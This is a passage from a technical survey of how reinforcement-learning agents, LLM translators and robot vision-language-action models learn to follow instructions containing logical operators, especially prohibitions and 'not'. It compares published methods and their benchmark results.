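The usual way to teach an agent to respect a prohibition is to give it a negative reward for a violation. The agent can then accept some violations in exchange for more successes. Suppose the reward is 1 for success, −1 for a violation and 0 for running out of time. A risky route that succeeds 90% of the time and breaks the prohibition 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.8, compared with 0.75 for a cautious route that never breaks it but succeeds only 75% of the time. An agent that maximises expected reward takes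 the risky route, although a person who says "never" would normally want the cautious one.

Guo and colleagues treat the things to avoid as a hard limit instead. The agent learns a second value function, which predicts the worst safety signal it will receive from now on (1 for a violation, −1 for none). If the agent can still avoid a violation, it learns to maximize reward while keeping this prediction at or below zero. If a violation is unavoidable, it learns only to make the prediction as low as possible. In practice the method approximates this rule with a learned weight on safety that varies from state to state, so it reduces violations without ruling them out.

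The difference is clearest in tasks without an end. Guo and colleagues let these run for ten times the length of a training run, which is 10,000 steps in the world of coloured regions. The share of runs with a violation was:

| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Keep visiting blue and green, never yellow or magenta | 39% | 7% |
| Keep visiting blue, yellow and green, never magenta | 38% | 3% |
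| Go to yellow and stay there, never touch any other colour | 13% | 3% |

If the risk is constant, a violation rate of 39% over 10,000 steps is about 5% for every 1,000, which is close to DeepLTL's rate on the shorter tasks. At a constant risk, GenZ-LTL's 7% over 10,000 steps would become about 52% over 100,000. A low violation rate in a short test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow an instruction containing "never".

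An agent can also obey a prohibition and still fail to reach its goal. Guo and colleagues tested the formula ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta) in layouts where blue and green were close to the agent but did not overlap. The other methods tended to get stuck trying to reach a place that was both blue and green, like the agent that looked for coffee and an office in the same cell. GenZ-LTL sets a time limit based on the longest time any subgoal took after training had stabilized. When the limit passes, it tries an alternative, in this case magenta. This is safe because the agent keeps avoiding yellow during the failed attempt.

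A time limit doesn't help if completing one subgoal makes a later one impossible. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) tested this in a world where all the green regions disappear as soon as the agent enters a purple one, so the agent can complete the task ◇purple ∧ ◇green only by going to green first. GenZ-LTL can't plan ahead because of the same simplification that makes it so reliable on long formulas. It succeeded in 51% of runs, about as often as if it had chosen the order at random. DeepLTL, whose policy receives the whole sequence, succeeded in 90%.

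### Learning the operators inside a network

StructLTL, proposed by Jackermeier and colleagues, builds some of the logic into the network. Like DeepLTL, it reads sequences of things to reach and avoid from an automaton, but it writes each of them as a short Boolean formula instead of a list of combinations. Suppose the propositions are a, b, c and d, and the automaton moves on when the true ones are {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} or {a, b, d}. These are exactly the combinations that contain a but not c, so StructLTL replaces the list with a ∧ ¬c. It finds the shortest such formula with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a method from the 1950s that is also used to simplify digital circuits.

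The program always puts the formula in the same form, as an *or* of one or more *and*s in which *not* applies only to single propositions. The network then builds up a numerical representation of the formula in stages:

- each proposition has its own learned vector, a list of numbers;
- if the proposition has a *not* in front of it, the network applies a learned linear transformation to the vector, which is the same for every proposition;
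- for *and*, the network adds up the vectors and applies a second learned transformation;
- for *or*, it adds up the results and applies a third.

An attention mechanism then adjusts the representation of the current step based on the later steps, which lets the agent avoid purple if it will need green afterwards.

In training, the agent is given a random sequence of formulas. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for doing something it should avoid. In the test with disappearing regions, StructLTL succeeded in 95% of runs. Jackermeier and colleagues also built a warehouse in which several propositions are often true at once, for instance when the agent is in region B carrying both a crate and a vase. GenZ-LTL could not merge its sensor readings there, so it used the plain code for subgoals.

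| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a crate and a vase to region B and put both down there | 58% | 78% | 97% |
| Take a crate to region B without putting it down on the way | 67% | 6% | 95% |
| Go to region A without picking anything up, then to the door, then to region B | 88% | 93% | 80% |

The last row, a prohibition on two things at once, is an exception to the general pattern. Jackermeier and colleagues plot violation rates over training but don't list the values, and they describe StructLTL's rates as generally lower than those of the other methods.

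The most informative experiment trained agents only on conjunctions of two propositions and tested them on conjunctions of three. For tasks such as "be in region A with a crate and a vase", StructLTL succeeded in 95–97% of runs, DeepLTL in 70–78% and GenZ-LTL in 57–77%. In the harder tests, the agent also had to put both objects down without leaving the region, which adds the condition ¬vase ∧ ¬crate ∧ region A. StructLTL succeeded in 77–96% of these runs and GenZ-LTL in 45–65%, but DeepLTL's success rate fell to 4–12%.

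This is better evidence of composition inside a network than GenZ-LTL's results on long formulas, because the learned part had to interpret input that was absent from its training. The network's design also matters. Performance in the warehouse was worse when Jackermeier and colleagues replaced the staged encoder with one that processed the formula as a string of symbols, or with a general-purpose network for diagrams. The general-purpose network learned quickly at first but then became unstable.

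Like the other methods, StructLTL needs some computation before it can start on a new formula. In the warehouse tests, building the automaton took about 0.4 seconds, and in the worst case the time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The agent builds the automaton once for each formula, and this step involves no learning.

### From sentences to formulas

Most people give instructions in sentences, so a practical agent also needs a way to translate them into logical formulas. Cohen, Nangue Tasse and other colleagues began connecting Boolean value functions to language instructions in 2021. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model as the translator. Its agent, CERLLA, works in BabyAI, a grid world where it receives an image and a sentence such as "pick up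 a red object that is not a ball".

Objects come in six colours and three shapes, which makes 18 kinds. The agent learns only the universal and empty tasks, over 19 million steps, and uses lookup to assemble a value function for each of the nine attributes from those two. With each function, the agent succeeds in 98% of runs on that attribute's task.

The language model doesn't know which attribute each function stands for. It receives only the names Symbol 0 to Symbol 8 and the signs for *and*, *or* and *not*, and has to work out the rest by trial:

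1. The program gives the language model the new sentence along with up to ten similar sentences that it has already translated successfully.
2. The language model writes ten candidate Boolean expressions.
3. For each candidate, the program combines the value functions accordingly, and the agent acts on the result for 100 episodes.
4. If the agent picks up a correct object in at least 92% of them, the program stores the sentence and the expression as an example for later. If it already has an expression for that sentence, it keeps the shorter one.

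The language model's first candidates are guesses. If the sentence is "pick up a red ball" and all ten candidates are different pairs joined by *and*, there is a 10 in 36 chance that one of them is right. A success shows that the two symbols mean "red" and "ball", but only later sentences show which is which.

Cohen and colleagues tested CERLLA on 162 instructions: nine attributes, their negations, and eight combinations using *and*, *or* and *not* for each of 18 colour-shape pairs. Using GPT-4, CERLLA succeeded 92% of the time after 600,000 steps of learning the language. An agent given the correct expression for every sentence did no better, so the remaining failures came from the value functions and from chance. A single network trained on images and sentences together reached about 80% after 21 million steps.

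That 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that ignored the instructions would succeed about half the time. The list of 162 instructions includes the negation of each one, so on average exactly half of the 18 kinds of object count as correct. However, the comparison favours CERLLA in one respect, because it started with the three logical operations built in, whereas the single network had to learn them.

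In a separate test of generalisation, Cohen and colleagues randomly split the instructions into 81 for training and 81 held out. CERLLA performed about equally well on both halves, while the single network did much worse on the held-out half. They plot these results but don't give exact figures. A random split will normally leave every attribute and every type of combination in the training half, so it tests whether the agent can combine known parts in new ways. No instruction has more than two attributes.

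The result also depended on the language model. With GPT-3.5, CERLLA did no better than the single network. Cohen and colleagues list some of the expressions it had stored, many of them needlessly complicated. The one for "an object that is not grey" was (Symbol 0 ∧ Symbol 1) ∨ ¬Symbol 4, where Symbol 0 means "ball" and Symbol 4 means "grey". Symbol 1 is some other colour or shape, and in either case (Symbol 0 ∧ Symbol 1) adds nothing to the goal set. The expression passes every test, but the unnecessary part makes it a poor example to learn from.

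A wrong expression can also pass a trial in the environment. For example, the goal "pick up an object that is not yellow or not a box" rules out only yellow boxes. The expression "not yellow" is wrong for this goal because it also excludes yellow balls and yellow keys. But any object that is not yellow satisfies the goal, so an agent using this expression will succeed whenever the room contains one. The program would accept the expression and, because it is shorter, prefer it to the correct one. Trials are therefore a good check on narrow goals such as "a red ball", but a poor one on the broad goals that *not* and *or* tend to produce.

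The trials also make CERLLA only partly zero-shot. Testing ten candidates for 100 episodes each takes 1,000 episodes for one sentence, and the agent needs feedback from the environment on whether it picked up the right object. The value functions combine without further learning, but the translator learns from rewards. Only the held-out sentences come close to a zero-shot test of the whole system, because the language model has to translate them using examples from other sentences.

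### Where the combining happens

These systems divide the work between programs and learned parts in different ways:

| System | What programs do | What the learned part does |
|---|---|---|
| Skill Machines | Order the steps; combine values for *and*, *or* and *not* | Estimates the value of reaching each end state |
| LTL2Action | Remove the finished parts of the formula | Interprets the rest of the formula and acts |
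| DeepLTL | Turn the formula into sequences; pick the one with the highest value | Follows a sequence of sets to reach and avoid |
| GenZ-LTL | Turn the formula into subgoals; merge the sensor readings | Reaches one thing while avoiding another |
| StructLTL | Turn the formula into a sequence of short formulas | Interprets *and*, *or* and *not* within each step, and acts |
| CERLLA | Combine values for *and*, *or* and *not*; run the trials | The language model writes the expression; the value functions guide the agent |

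In Skill Machines and CERLLA, an engineer could change *and* to *or* by editing a line of code, without retraining anything, because the value functions store the routes to goals and the logic is applied outside them. GenZ-LTL's policy is even less involved in the logic, since it receives the same two kinds of reading for every formula. Correct behaviour on a new formula is therefore little evidence of how the learned parts of these three agents represent goals. The exception is the language model in CERLLA, which has to choose the right operators for each sentence.

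Only LTL2Action and StructLTL have an acting network that must interpret *not* itself. LTL2Action did poorly on unfamiliar formulas. StructLTL did well, using one learned transformation as *not* for every proposition. But the program had already moved each *not* inwards until it applied to a single proposition, so StructLTL's success doesn't show that its network could negate a whole goal such as "a crate and a vase".

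## Learning the word "not" by trial and error

StructLTL reserves one learned transformation for *not*, and a program determines where its network applies it. Other agents receive "not" as a word or a symbol in a picture, like any other, and must learn its effect from which behaviour earns a reward.

An agent may treat each negation it has practised as a separate name, so researchers leave some combinations out of training. They train an agent to find teddies and to find things that are not boxes, then ask it for something that is not a teddy. The ability to recombine known parts is called *systematicity*. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn illustrated it with the example that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

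### A room with two objects

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) ran this test in a simulated 3D room. The agent receives an instruction in words and a first-person view of the room. It has 26 actions for moving, looking around and handling objects. Its design has no component specific to logic. One small network processes the image, another reads the instruction word by word, and a third, which has a memory, combines their outputs and chooses an action.

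In each trial, the room contained two different objects in random positions. If the instruction was "find a box", the agent earned a reward by going up to the box and looking at it for a few moments. If the instruction was "find a not box", the room still contained a box, but the agent had to find the other object to earn the reward. Hill and colleagues trained the agent on positive instructions for every object and on negated instructions for only some of them. They then tested it on negated instructions for eight other objects, including a teddy, a cushion and a rubber duck. By then the agent had learned to find a teddy and had followed many instructions containing "not", but it had never received an instruction containing both words.

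| Words negated in training | Accuracy on those words | Accuracy on the eight held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

An agent that understood none of the instruction would guess and be right 50% of the time. The agent trained on six negated words did worse, so a failure to understand can't alone explain its score. When told to find something that was not a teddy, it went to the teddy more often than to the other object. An agent that always ignored "not" would score 0%, so this agent was closer to guessing than to consistently doing the opposite of what it was told.

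Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned "not box" as a name for the other five training objects. That interpretation always works in training but gives no answer for "not teddy". If neither object in the room was one of the six, the agent could only have guessed, so something else must have drawn it to the teddy. The likely cause is the positive instructions, because the agent had earned a reward for finding the teddy whenever a training instruction contained "teddy", whereas "box" had appeared in both positive and negative instructions.

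The score of 78% is well above chance, but it includes lucky guesses. Assuming the agent guessed whenever it didn't apply *not* correctly, it applied the word correctly in 56% of trials after training on 100 words, and in only 20% after training on 40. Even on the 100 training words, this estimate was 82%.

The same kind of agent generalised verbs much more easily. After learning to find a set of objects and to lift some of them, it could lift the others almost perfectly. It could also put objects on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy when it had previously only lifted them. Going to the object named in the instruction helps the agent with these new combinations, but leads it to the wrong object when the instruction contains "not".

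The 100-word set included furniture and kitchen appliances, which the smaller sets lacked, so part of the improvement may have come from a wider range of objects rather than from more words. Hill and colleagues also don't report how much these scores varied between training runs, as they do for several of their other experiments.

### Learning from six objects

León and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn *not* from about six negated words instead of a hundred. To make the results comparable, they gave *not* the same meaning as in Hill's experiment, so "not wood" is an exclusion goal.

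Their agents take instructions in *task temporal logic*, a small language designed to be easy to learn. A basic task is to reach an object (wood), something other than that object (wood ~), or either of two objects (wood ∨ iron). Longer instructions chain these together. For example, (grass ~); grass; (workbench ∪ toolshed) means "get something different from grass, then get grass, then use the workbench or the toolshed". *Not* applies only to single objects, and "wood and iron" is short for getting both in either order. A program splits each long instruction into basic tasks and passes them to the network one at a time, so the network only has to learn the operators *not* and *or*.

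León and colleagues used two grid worlds. In the first, modelled on the game Minecraft, each object is a random pattern of 9 by 9 pixels, and the instruction is a row of pictures above the map. The pictures show what the objects look like, so the agent can receive instructions about new objects. In the second, MiniGrid, the instructions are in words, so the agent first has to practise positive instructions with every object, as in Hill's room.

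With six training objects, there are 42 basic instructions: 6 positive, 6 negated and 30 with *or*. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a correct object, −1 for reaching a wrong one, and a small penalty for each step. Reaching a wrong object does not end the run, so the agent can still go on to reach a correct one.

The networks differed mainly in their first layers, which slide small filters across the image in fixed steps. In a *strongly aligned* network, the filters and steps fit the tiles of the grid, and the output has exactly one position for each tile, so every object has its own position. León and colleagues designed such a network for each world. They compared it with a standard network from research on Atari games, whose filters do not fit the tiles of the Minecraft-style grid, and with a ResNet, the type Hill and colleagues had used. The ResNet's filters fit the tiles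 of that grid, but its output does not have one position per tile.

### How total reward hid the failure

León and colleagues scaled the scores so that an agent moving at random gets 1. By this measure, the Atari network generalised best after training on six objects in the Minecraft-style grid. It averaged 2.87 on instructions about new objects, compared with 2.72 for the ResNet and only 1.80 for the aligned network.

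The maps with one good and one bad object reversed that ranking. If the good object is iron and the bad one is wood, "not wood" is a reliable instruction and "not iron" is a deceptive one. These are the scores for negated instructions about new objects:

| Network | 6 training objects, reliable | 6 training objects, deceptive | 20 training objects, reliable | 20 training objects, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
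| Atari | 3.82 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.97 |
| ResNet | 3.52 | 3.49 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Aligned | 2.20 | 0.44 | 4.40 | 0.14 |
| Aligned, with random filters | 2.23 | 1.04 | 2.25 | 0.94 |

The Atari network scored the same whatever the instruction. An agent can do this by going quickly from one object to the next. If the first is wrong, it loses a point but soon reaches the right one, so it still scores more than a random walker, which takes a long time to reach anything. With reliable instructions, the aligned network earned less than the Atari network, but five times as much as it did with deceptive ones. With deceptive instructions it did worse than the random walker, as expected of an agent that follows instructions.

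León and colleagues count an agent as generalising if it earns about twice as much reward from reliable instructions as from deceptive ones, a ratio they consider roughly comparable to Hill's result with 100 words. With six objects, only the two aligned networks passed. The one with random filters passed even though training never adjusted its first layers, which suggests that the layout of those layers matters a great deal. However, results varied widely between runs. The aligned network's score averaged 2.20 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.30.

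The same problem appeared with longer instructions. After training on 20 objects, the Atari agent needed only 21 steps per instruction, compared with 33 for the aligned agent and 110 for a random walker. But it scored only 2.99, compared with 7.45 for the aligned agent. It was quick because it didn't take care to avoid the wrong objects.

The Atari network's failure had nothing to do with *not* in particular. On positive instructions about new objects, it scored 3.89 when they were reliable and 3.92 when they were deceptive, so it could not follow "get iron" either. Without this comparison, it would have been easy to blame the negation. The same network passed in MiniGrid, where its filters do fit the tiles, scoring 2.83 on reliable and 0.44 on deceptive negated instructions after training on six objects. (The instructions there were also in words, so the filters may not be the whole explanation.)

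In MiniGrid, the ResNet's filters did not fit the tiles. It failed with six training objects, scoring 3.02 and 2.97, but with twenty it scored 5.05 and 0.20, almost the same as the aligned network's 5.03 and 0.16. More examples can therefore overcome a poor fit, at least when the instructions are in words.

### Six examples or a hundred

Hill's agent barely beat chance after training on 40 negated words, while León's ResNet passed with 20 objects. León and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stopped. They set aside six more objects as a *validation set*, tested each agent on them at intervals during training, and kept the version of the network that did best. Hill and colleagues had no such set. To measure its effect, León and colleagues also trained the ResNet on 20 objects in the Minecraft-style grid until its performance levelled off:

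| Instructions about new objects | Reliable | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, version chosen by validation | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| Positive, trained to the end | 3.08 | 1.34 |
| Negated, version chosen by validation | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Negated, trained to the end | 1.18 | 1.61 |

The extra training barely changed the results for positive instructions but reversed them for negated ones. The agent now earned more when a negated instruction pointed to the wrong object, much like Hill's agent with six words. The network seems to have first learned a *not* that worked on new objects, then lost it as it fitted the training objects more closely. This change was not visible in the training scores.

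This is a good explanation of the gap between the two studies, but León and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in Hill's room, and the set-ups differ in other ways:

| | Hill and colleagues | León and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| World | 3D room, seen from the agent's position | Flat grid, made of equal tiles |
| Form of instruction | Words | Pictures or words |
| Objects negated in training | 6, 40 or 100 | 6 or 20 |
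| Visual network | ResNet | ResNet, Atari network and networks fitted to the grid |
| Validation set | No | Yes |
| Evidence of following "not" | Right object more than half the time | About twice the reward from reliable instructions |

The figure of six objects is also a little low, because it excludes the validation objects. The network never trained on those, but León and colleagues used its performance on them to decide which version to keep, so the whole procedure needed twelve objects. The networks that succeeded with six in the Minecraft-style grid also relied on the designer knowing the tile size. A camera image of a kitchen has no tiles, and for such cases León and colleagues suggest searching for a suitable visual network instead of using a generic one.

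### The position of the symbol, and the trouble with "or"

The order of the symbols affected learning when the instructions were pictures. If the negation symbol came before the object, the agent concentrated on the positive tasks first, and training could stall there. If it came after, the agent learned positive and negated tasks together. León and colleagues report this as an observation and give no figures.

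They doubt that it has anything to do with language, because the network processes the whole row of pictures at once. Their explanation is that a positive instruction has one picture and a negated one has two, so putting the symbol second forces the network to use both positions to tell the two kinds apart. This order also keeps the object's picture in the same position whether or not the instruction negates it, which may be just as important. Putting a plus sign in front of positive instructions would have both effects, and León and colleagues used one in their next study.

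*Or* was the hardest test for these agents, although it was the first operation that researchers could perform exactly on learned value functions. In the main test, the instruction names two objects and the map contains four, two good and two bad. In the Minecraft-style grid, the aligned network passed after training on six objects, scoring 2.23 with reliable instructions and 0.57 with deceptive ones. The ResNet trained on 20 objects had passed the *not* test but failed this one, scoring 2.16 with reliable instructions and 2.23 with deceptive ones.

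Results from MiniGrid suggest one reason. The ResNet trained on 20 objects had learned to follow the first of the two object names and mostly disregarded the second. When only the first object was on the map, it scored 6.14 with reliable instructions and 1.49 with deceptive ones. When only the second was there, it scored 2.60 with reliable instructions and 2.37 with deceptive ones.

Training on *or* also required carefully chosen maps. Some had to contain only one of the named objects, because otherwise the agent could learn to rely on a single position in the instruction. Others had to contain both, because otherwise the agent would pursue each with similar probability instead of choosing the closer or safer one. Van Niekerk and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they trained a single network to keep several good options available.

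### Avoiding something on the way

An exclusion goal only requires the agent to reach something else. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2021), in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, moved closer to a prohibition with instructions such as "avoid grass until you reach an axe or a sword". The ban ends when the agent reaches its goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step that breaks the ban, but the run continues and it can still succeed. Each of the two grid worlds had at least 200,000 training tasks.

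For a test with new objects, León and colleagues always rewarded the agent for the same kind of task, avoiding one thing until it reached another, but varied what they told it. The instruction was either complete, or left out the ban, or told the agent to travel over the very thing it should avoid. A random walker scores 12.5. An agent that has learned what the negation means should do best with the complete instruction, fall back when the ban is missing, and drop below 12.5 when the ban is reversed. These are the results for some of the networks:

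| Network | Complete instruction | Ban left out | Ban reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 44.6 | 20.3 | 8.7 |
| Simple, with goal channel | 70.6 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| Attention | 55.8 | 16.9 | 10.8 |
| Attention, with goal channel | 43.8 | 19.9 | 15.0 |
| PrediNet | 17.5 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| PrediNet, with goal channel | 43.6 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

The middle column makes this a better test than deception alone because it shows how much the agent gains from being told about the ban. Five of the eight networks gained a lot. PrediNet, which was designed to represent relations between objects, did slightly better without being told. Two versions of another relational network scored about 14 with the complete instruction, hardly better than chance.

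The *goal channel* changes the network's structure so that one part processes the scene without access to the instruction. Another part combines the scene with the instruction, but can pass on only 16 numbers, which are meant to represent the current goal. This limit is meant to stop the network from tying its decisions too closely to the training objects. On this test, the channel greatly improved PrediNet and the simple network but made the attention network worse.

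Overall reward was again a poor measure of how well an agent handled *not*. PrediNet with a goal channel scored 65.3 on a mixture of unfamiliar tasks in the largest maps, and the simple network with the same channel scored 41.3, on a scale where the best single run gets 100. But the simple network did far better on the test of negation.

### A much larger set of goals

In the same year, DeepMind trained agents on a far wider range of goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a collection of simulated 3D worlds in which two or three players pursue separate goals. These goals draw on 212 basic conditions, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere" or "the opponent can see me". A goal joins conditions or their negations with *and*, and can join several such combinations with *or*.

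The player earns a reward at every moment when its goal is satisfied, so *not* has a different meaning here from the ones it has in the grid worlds. In hide and seek, the hider's goal is for the opponent not to see it. The hider tries to stay unseen for as long as possible, and if it is seen, it loses only the reward for those moments.

Stooke and colleagues built part of *or* into the network. The network estimates a separate value for each alternative and can switch its attention to the best one. Training pushes its estimate for the whole goal to be at least as high as its estimate for any single alternative. The trained agent's estimates met this condition about 90% of the time.

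The final agent earned some reward in every held-out test task that a human could solve. It had never trained on hide and seek, but as the hider it moved away from its opponent, often to the far side of a raised platform. In another new task, a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns a reward while the sphere is neither touching the red floor at the bottom nor held by the agent. An earlier version kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, which earned a little reward during each fall. The final version threw the sphere back up the slope and blocked its path, and often pinned it against a wall.

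These results show that agents can learn useful behaviour for many goals that contain *not*, but the experiment doesn't repeat Hill's test. Stooke and colleagues held out whole games, not individual negated conditions, so the agent could have practised "not holding the purple sphere" in many other games before meeting it in a held-out one. Earning some reward is also easy with a negated goal, since such conditions are often true before the agent does anything. A test with deceptive goals would have been more informative.

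All these agents are old, and Hill's and León's are also very small. The part of Hill's agent that processed instructions had a state of 128 numbers, and the agent learned "not" entirely from rewards in one simulated room. Current models are usually trained on huge amounts of text containing the word before they are trained to act, so we can't infer how many examples they would need from the number Hill's agent needed. Even so, *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that large language models can recognise negation only to some extent in sentences that differ from the examples in their prompt. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026), robot models trained only on affirmative commands failed at most negated commands until they were also trained on negated examples.

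## Robot models given negated instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a sentence into robot movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned to answer questions about pictures. They record people operating a robot by remote control and label each recording with a command such as "pick up the cup". The network learns to predict the next short sequence of movements from the images, the command and the positions of the robot's joints. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes this training method for π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Hill's and León's agents learned from rewards, but a VLA trained this way only imitates, so it never receives a penalty for going to the wrong object. The commands are also nearly all affirmative, since a label normally describes what the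 robot did.

### Exclusions in NegaBench

Li, Sun and colleagues built a test called NegaBench for *Tell Robot What Not to Do*. It has ten scenarios for a simulated robot with two arms, two for each of five kinds of exclusion:

| What the instruction excludes | Example | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| An object | "Place any food except the chips on the plate" | Fries or a hamburger |
| An attribute | "Pick up the drink that is not red" | The green drink |
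| A comparison | "Pick the cup but not the nearest one" | A cup farther away |
| A destination | "Pick up the tomato but do not place it into the box" | Putting it on the plate |
| Several things at once | "Pick up a dumbbell, not the red one and not the biggest one" | The small black dumbbell |

These are all exclusion goals, and a run counts as a success only if the robot completes the task and respects every exclusion.

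Each scenario also has affirmative commands for the same scene, such as picking up the green drink or the red one. A model that fetches whichever drink is requested must be using the words, but VLAs can ignore affirmative commands too. When Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, asked for a visible object other than the usual one, every model they tested still mostly picked up the usual one. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports a similar tendency to fall back on well-practised tasks.

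Li and colleagues first trained three VLAs on 1,560 affirmative demonstrations. Two were π0 and its successor π0.5, and the third was GR00T, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They then trained the models again with another 800 demonstrations of negated instructions. The table shows average success rates, with 100 runs for each instruction:

| Model | Affirmative training: affirmative commands | Affirmative training: negated commands | Both kinds of training: affirmative commands | Both kinds of training: negated commands |
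|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.77% | 2.60% | 91.41% | 88.60% |
| GR00T | 71.09% | 1.05% | 75.46% | 68.85% |
| π0 | 68.20% | 15.40% | 71.68% | 71.25% |

After affirmative training, scores on negated commands were far lower than guessing would produce. In the scenario with chips, fries and a hamburger, two of the three foods are always permitted, so picking one at random would be right about two times in three, but π0.5 succeeded in 5% of runs. It could move the foods correctly, since it placed the requested one properly in 95% of runs with affirmative commands. With negated commands, it must usually have gone for the excluded food or failed in some other way that the affirmative commands did not provoke. The success rates don't distinguish between these explanations, but the sample runs that Li and colleagues illustrate show the robot breaking the exclusion.

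π0's higher average comes largely from the two attribute scenarios, where it succeeded in 44% of negated runs. This is weak evidence that it understood "not". In one of these scenarios it succeeded in 52% of runs with either kind of command, which is about what choosing between two objects at random would produce.

Training on negated demonstrations largely solved the problem, but the test used the same 13 negated instructions as the training. The improvement shows that a VLA can learn to follow these particular instructions, but leaves open whether it learned a *not* it could apply elsewhere.

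### Rewriting the command first

Another option is to remove the negation before the command reaches the VLA. Li and colleagues tried this with the version of π0.5 trained only on affirmative commands. Before π0.5 generated each new set of movements, Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, wrote it an affirmative command based on the instruction and a camera image.

This raised success on negated instructions from 2.60% to 55.70%. However, Qwen also rewrote affirmative commands, and success on those fell from 92.77% to 71.58%. Results varied with the kind of exclusion, from 94% for attributes to 25.5% for comparisons. Qwen turned "the drink that is not red" into "the green drink", which gave π0.5 the affirmative instruction it needed. But it shortened "place any food except the chips on the plate" to "place any food on the plate", and it returned the instruction about the dumbbell unchanged.

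This system, like CERLLA, which translates sentences into formulas, uses a language model outside the network that acts to handle negation. But Qwen's commands were sent directly to the robot, without trial runs like CERLLA's. Qwen was also small and not trained for this task, so 55.70% is not an upper limit for rewriting.

Hi Robot uses a rewriter trained partly on negated requests. The rewriter is a vision-language model that receives the user's request and the camera images, and about once a second it issues a short command such as "pick up the cup". A separate vision-language-action model, π0, carries out the command. To train the rewriter, Shi and colleagues took recordings with short labels and had another vision-language model invent requests that could have led to them, including some with instructions about what not to do.

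In tests, Hi Robot controlled real robots that cleared tables, made sandwiches and collected groceries. Requests included clearing away the trash but not the dishes, and making a sandwich for someone allergic to pickles. Each method had 20 trials per task, and an evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether the robot's commands fitted the request. Hi Robot's accuracy was on average more than 40% higher than that of a system that used GPT-4o as its high-level model.

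The comparison with π0 alone is more relevant to negation. Even after training on the same invented requests, π0 without an upper model often went back to clearing everything off the table. When a human expert issued the short commands, π0 carried them out almost flawlessly, so it had the necessary skills but was poor at choosing which ones a complicated request called for. The scores combine requests with and without negation, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from handling "not" better.

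### How NegaAlign works

Li and colleagues also propose a fix inside the VLA, called NegaAlign, which needs no demonstrations of negated instructions. For each negated instruction, they write down the affirmative commands that satisfy it and one that it rules out. For example, "Place any food except the chips on the plate" permits the commands for fries and hamburger and rules out the one for chips. They then freeze the trained VLA and insert small layers into its vision-language part. In π0.5, they insert eight of these layers, which account for 11.6 million of the 3.7 billion parameters.

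During training, each new layer and the frozen model work together as follows:

1. The layer condenses the instruction into 256 numbers. Of these, 224 represent its content and 32 represent its *polarity*, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated.
2. From the polarity numbers, the layer computes a gate g between 0 and 1. Training pushes g towards 0 for affirmative instructions and towards 1 for negated ones.
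3. From the content numbers, a small network predicts the content of a permitted command. The layer uses this prediction to calculate a shift Δh for each word and changes the word's representation from h to h + gΔh. If g is near 0, the instruction passes through almost unchanged.
4. The frozen model processes the same camera image twice, once with a permitted command and once with the excluded one. The parts of the image whose representations differ most tend to show the objects that matter. Training makes the representations of these parts under the negated instruction match those under the permitted command.

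The last step is necessary because the part of the VLA that produces movements gets most of its information about the command through the image representations. After training, the robot needs only the original model and the new layers.

With NegaAlign, π0.5 succeeded on 88.45% of negated instructions, almost the same as after training on negated demonstrations. The extra training took 4.6 hours instead of 179.9. The other models improved less, π0 to 63.30% and GR00T to 57.75%, and both did worse than with negated demonstrations. Success on affirmative instructions changed by less than two percentage points in all three models.

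NegaAlign adapts a VLA to what Li and colleagues call "a given set of target negated instructions". They trained the new layers on 13 such instructions and tested the models on the same 13. None of these excludes the hamburger, for example, so "any food except the hamburger" would test zero-shot negation. The results don't show how the robot would respond to it.

The training also doesn't require the layers to learn a general *not*. In 11 of the 13 cases, Li and colleagues supply only one permitted command. For example, they pair "not the nearest" cup with "the farthest". The middle cup isn't the nearest either, and Qwen's rewritten command for the same instruction was to pick that one. A network could do well by learning "not the nearest" as another name for "the farthest", much as León's agents did with "not copper".

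### The knife and the steel bowl

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm, using five household instructions for which a mistake could cause damage or injury. They ran each one 50 times before and after adding NegaAlign:

| Instruction | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a piece of tableware, but not the knife | 17 | 37 |
| Put meat and vegetables on the plates without mixing them | 9 | 40 |
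| Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks | 4 | 47 |
| Put everything in the cabinet except the diamond | 1 | 50 |
| Put a bowl in the microwave, but not the steel one | 0 | 48 |
| All five | 12.4% | 88.8% |

Before the change, the robot put the ceramic bowl in the microwave in 24 of 25 attempts when the instruction named that bowl, but it never succeeded when the instruction only ruled out the steel bowl.

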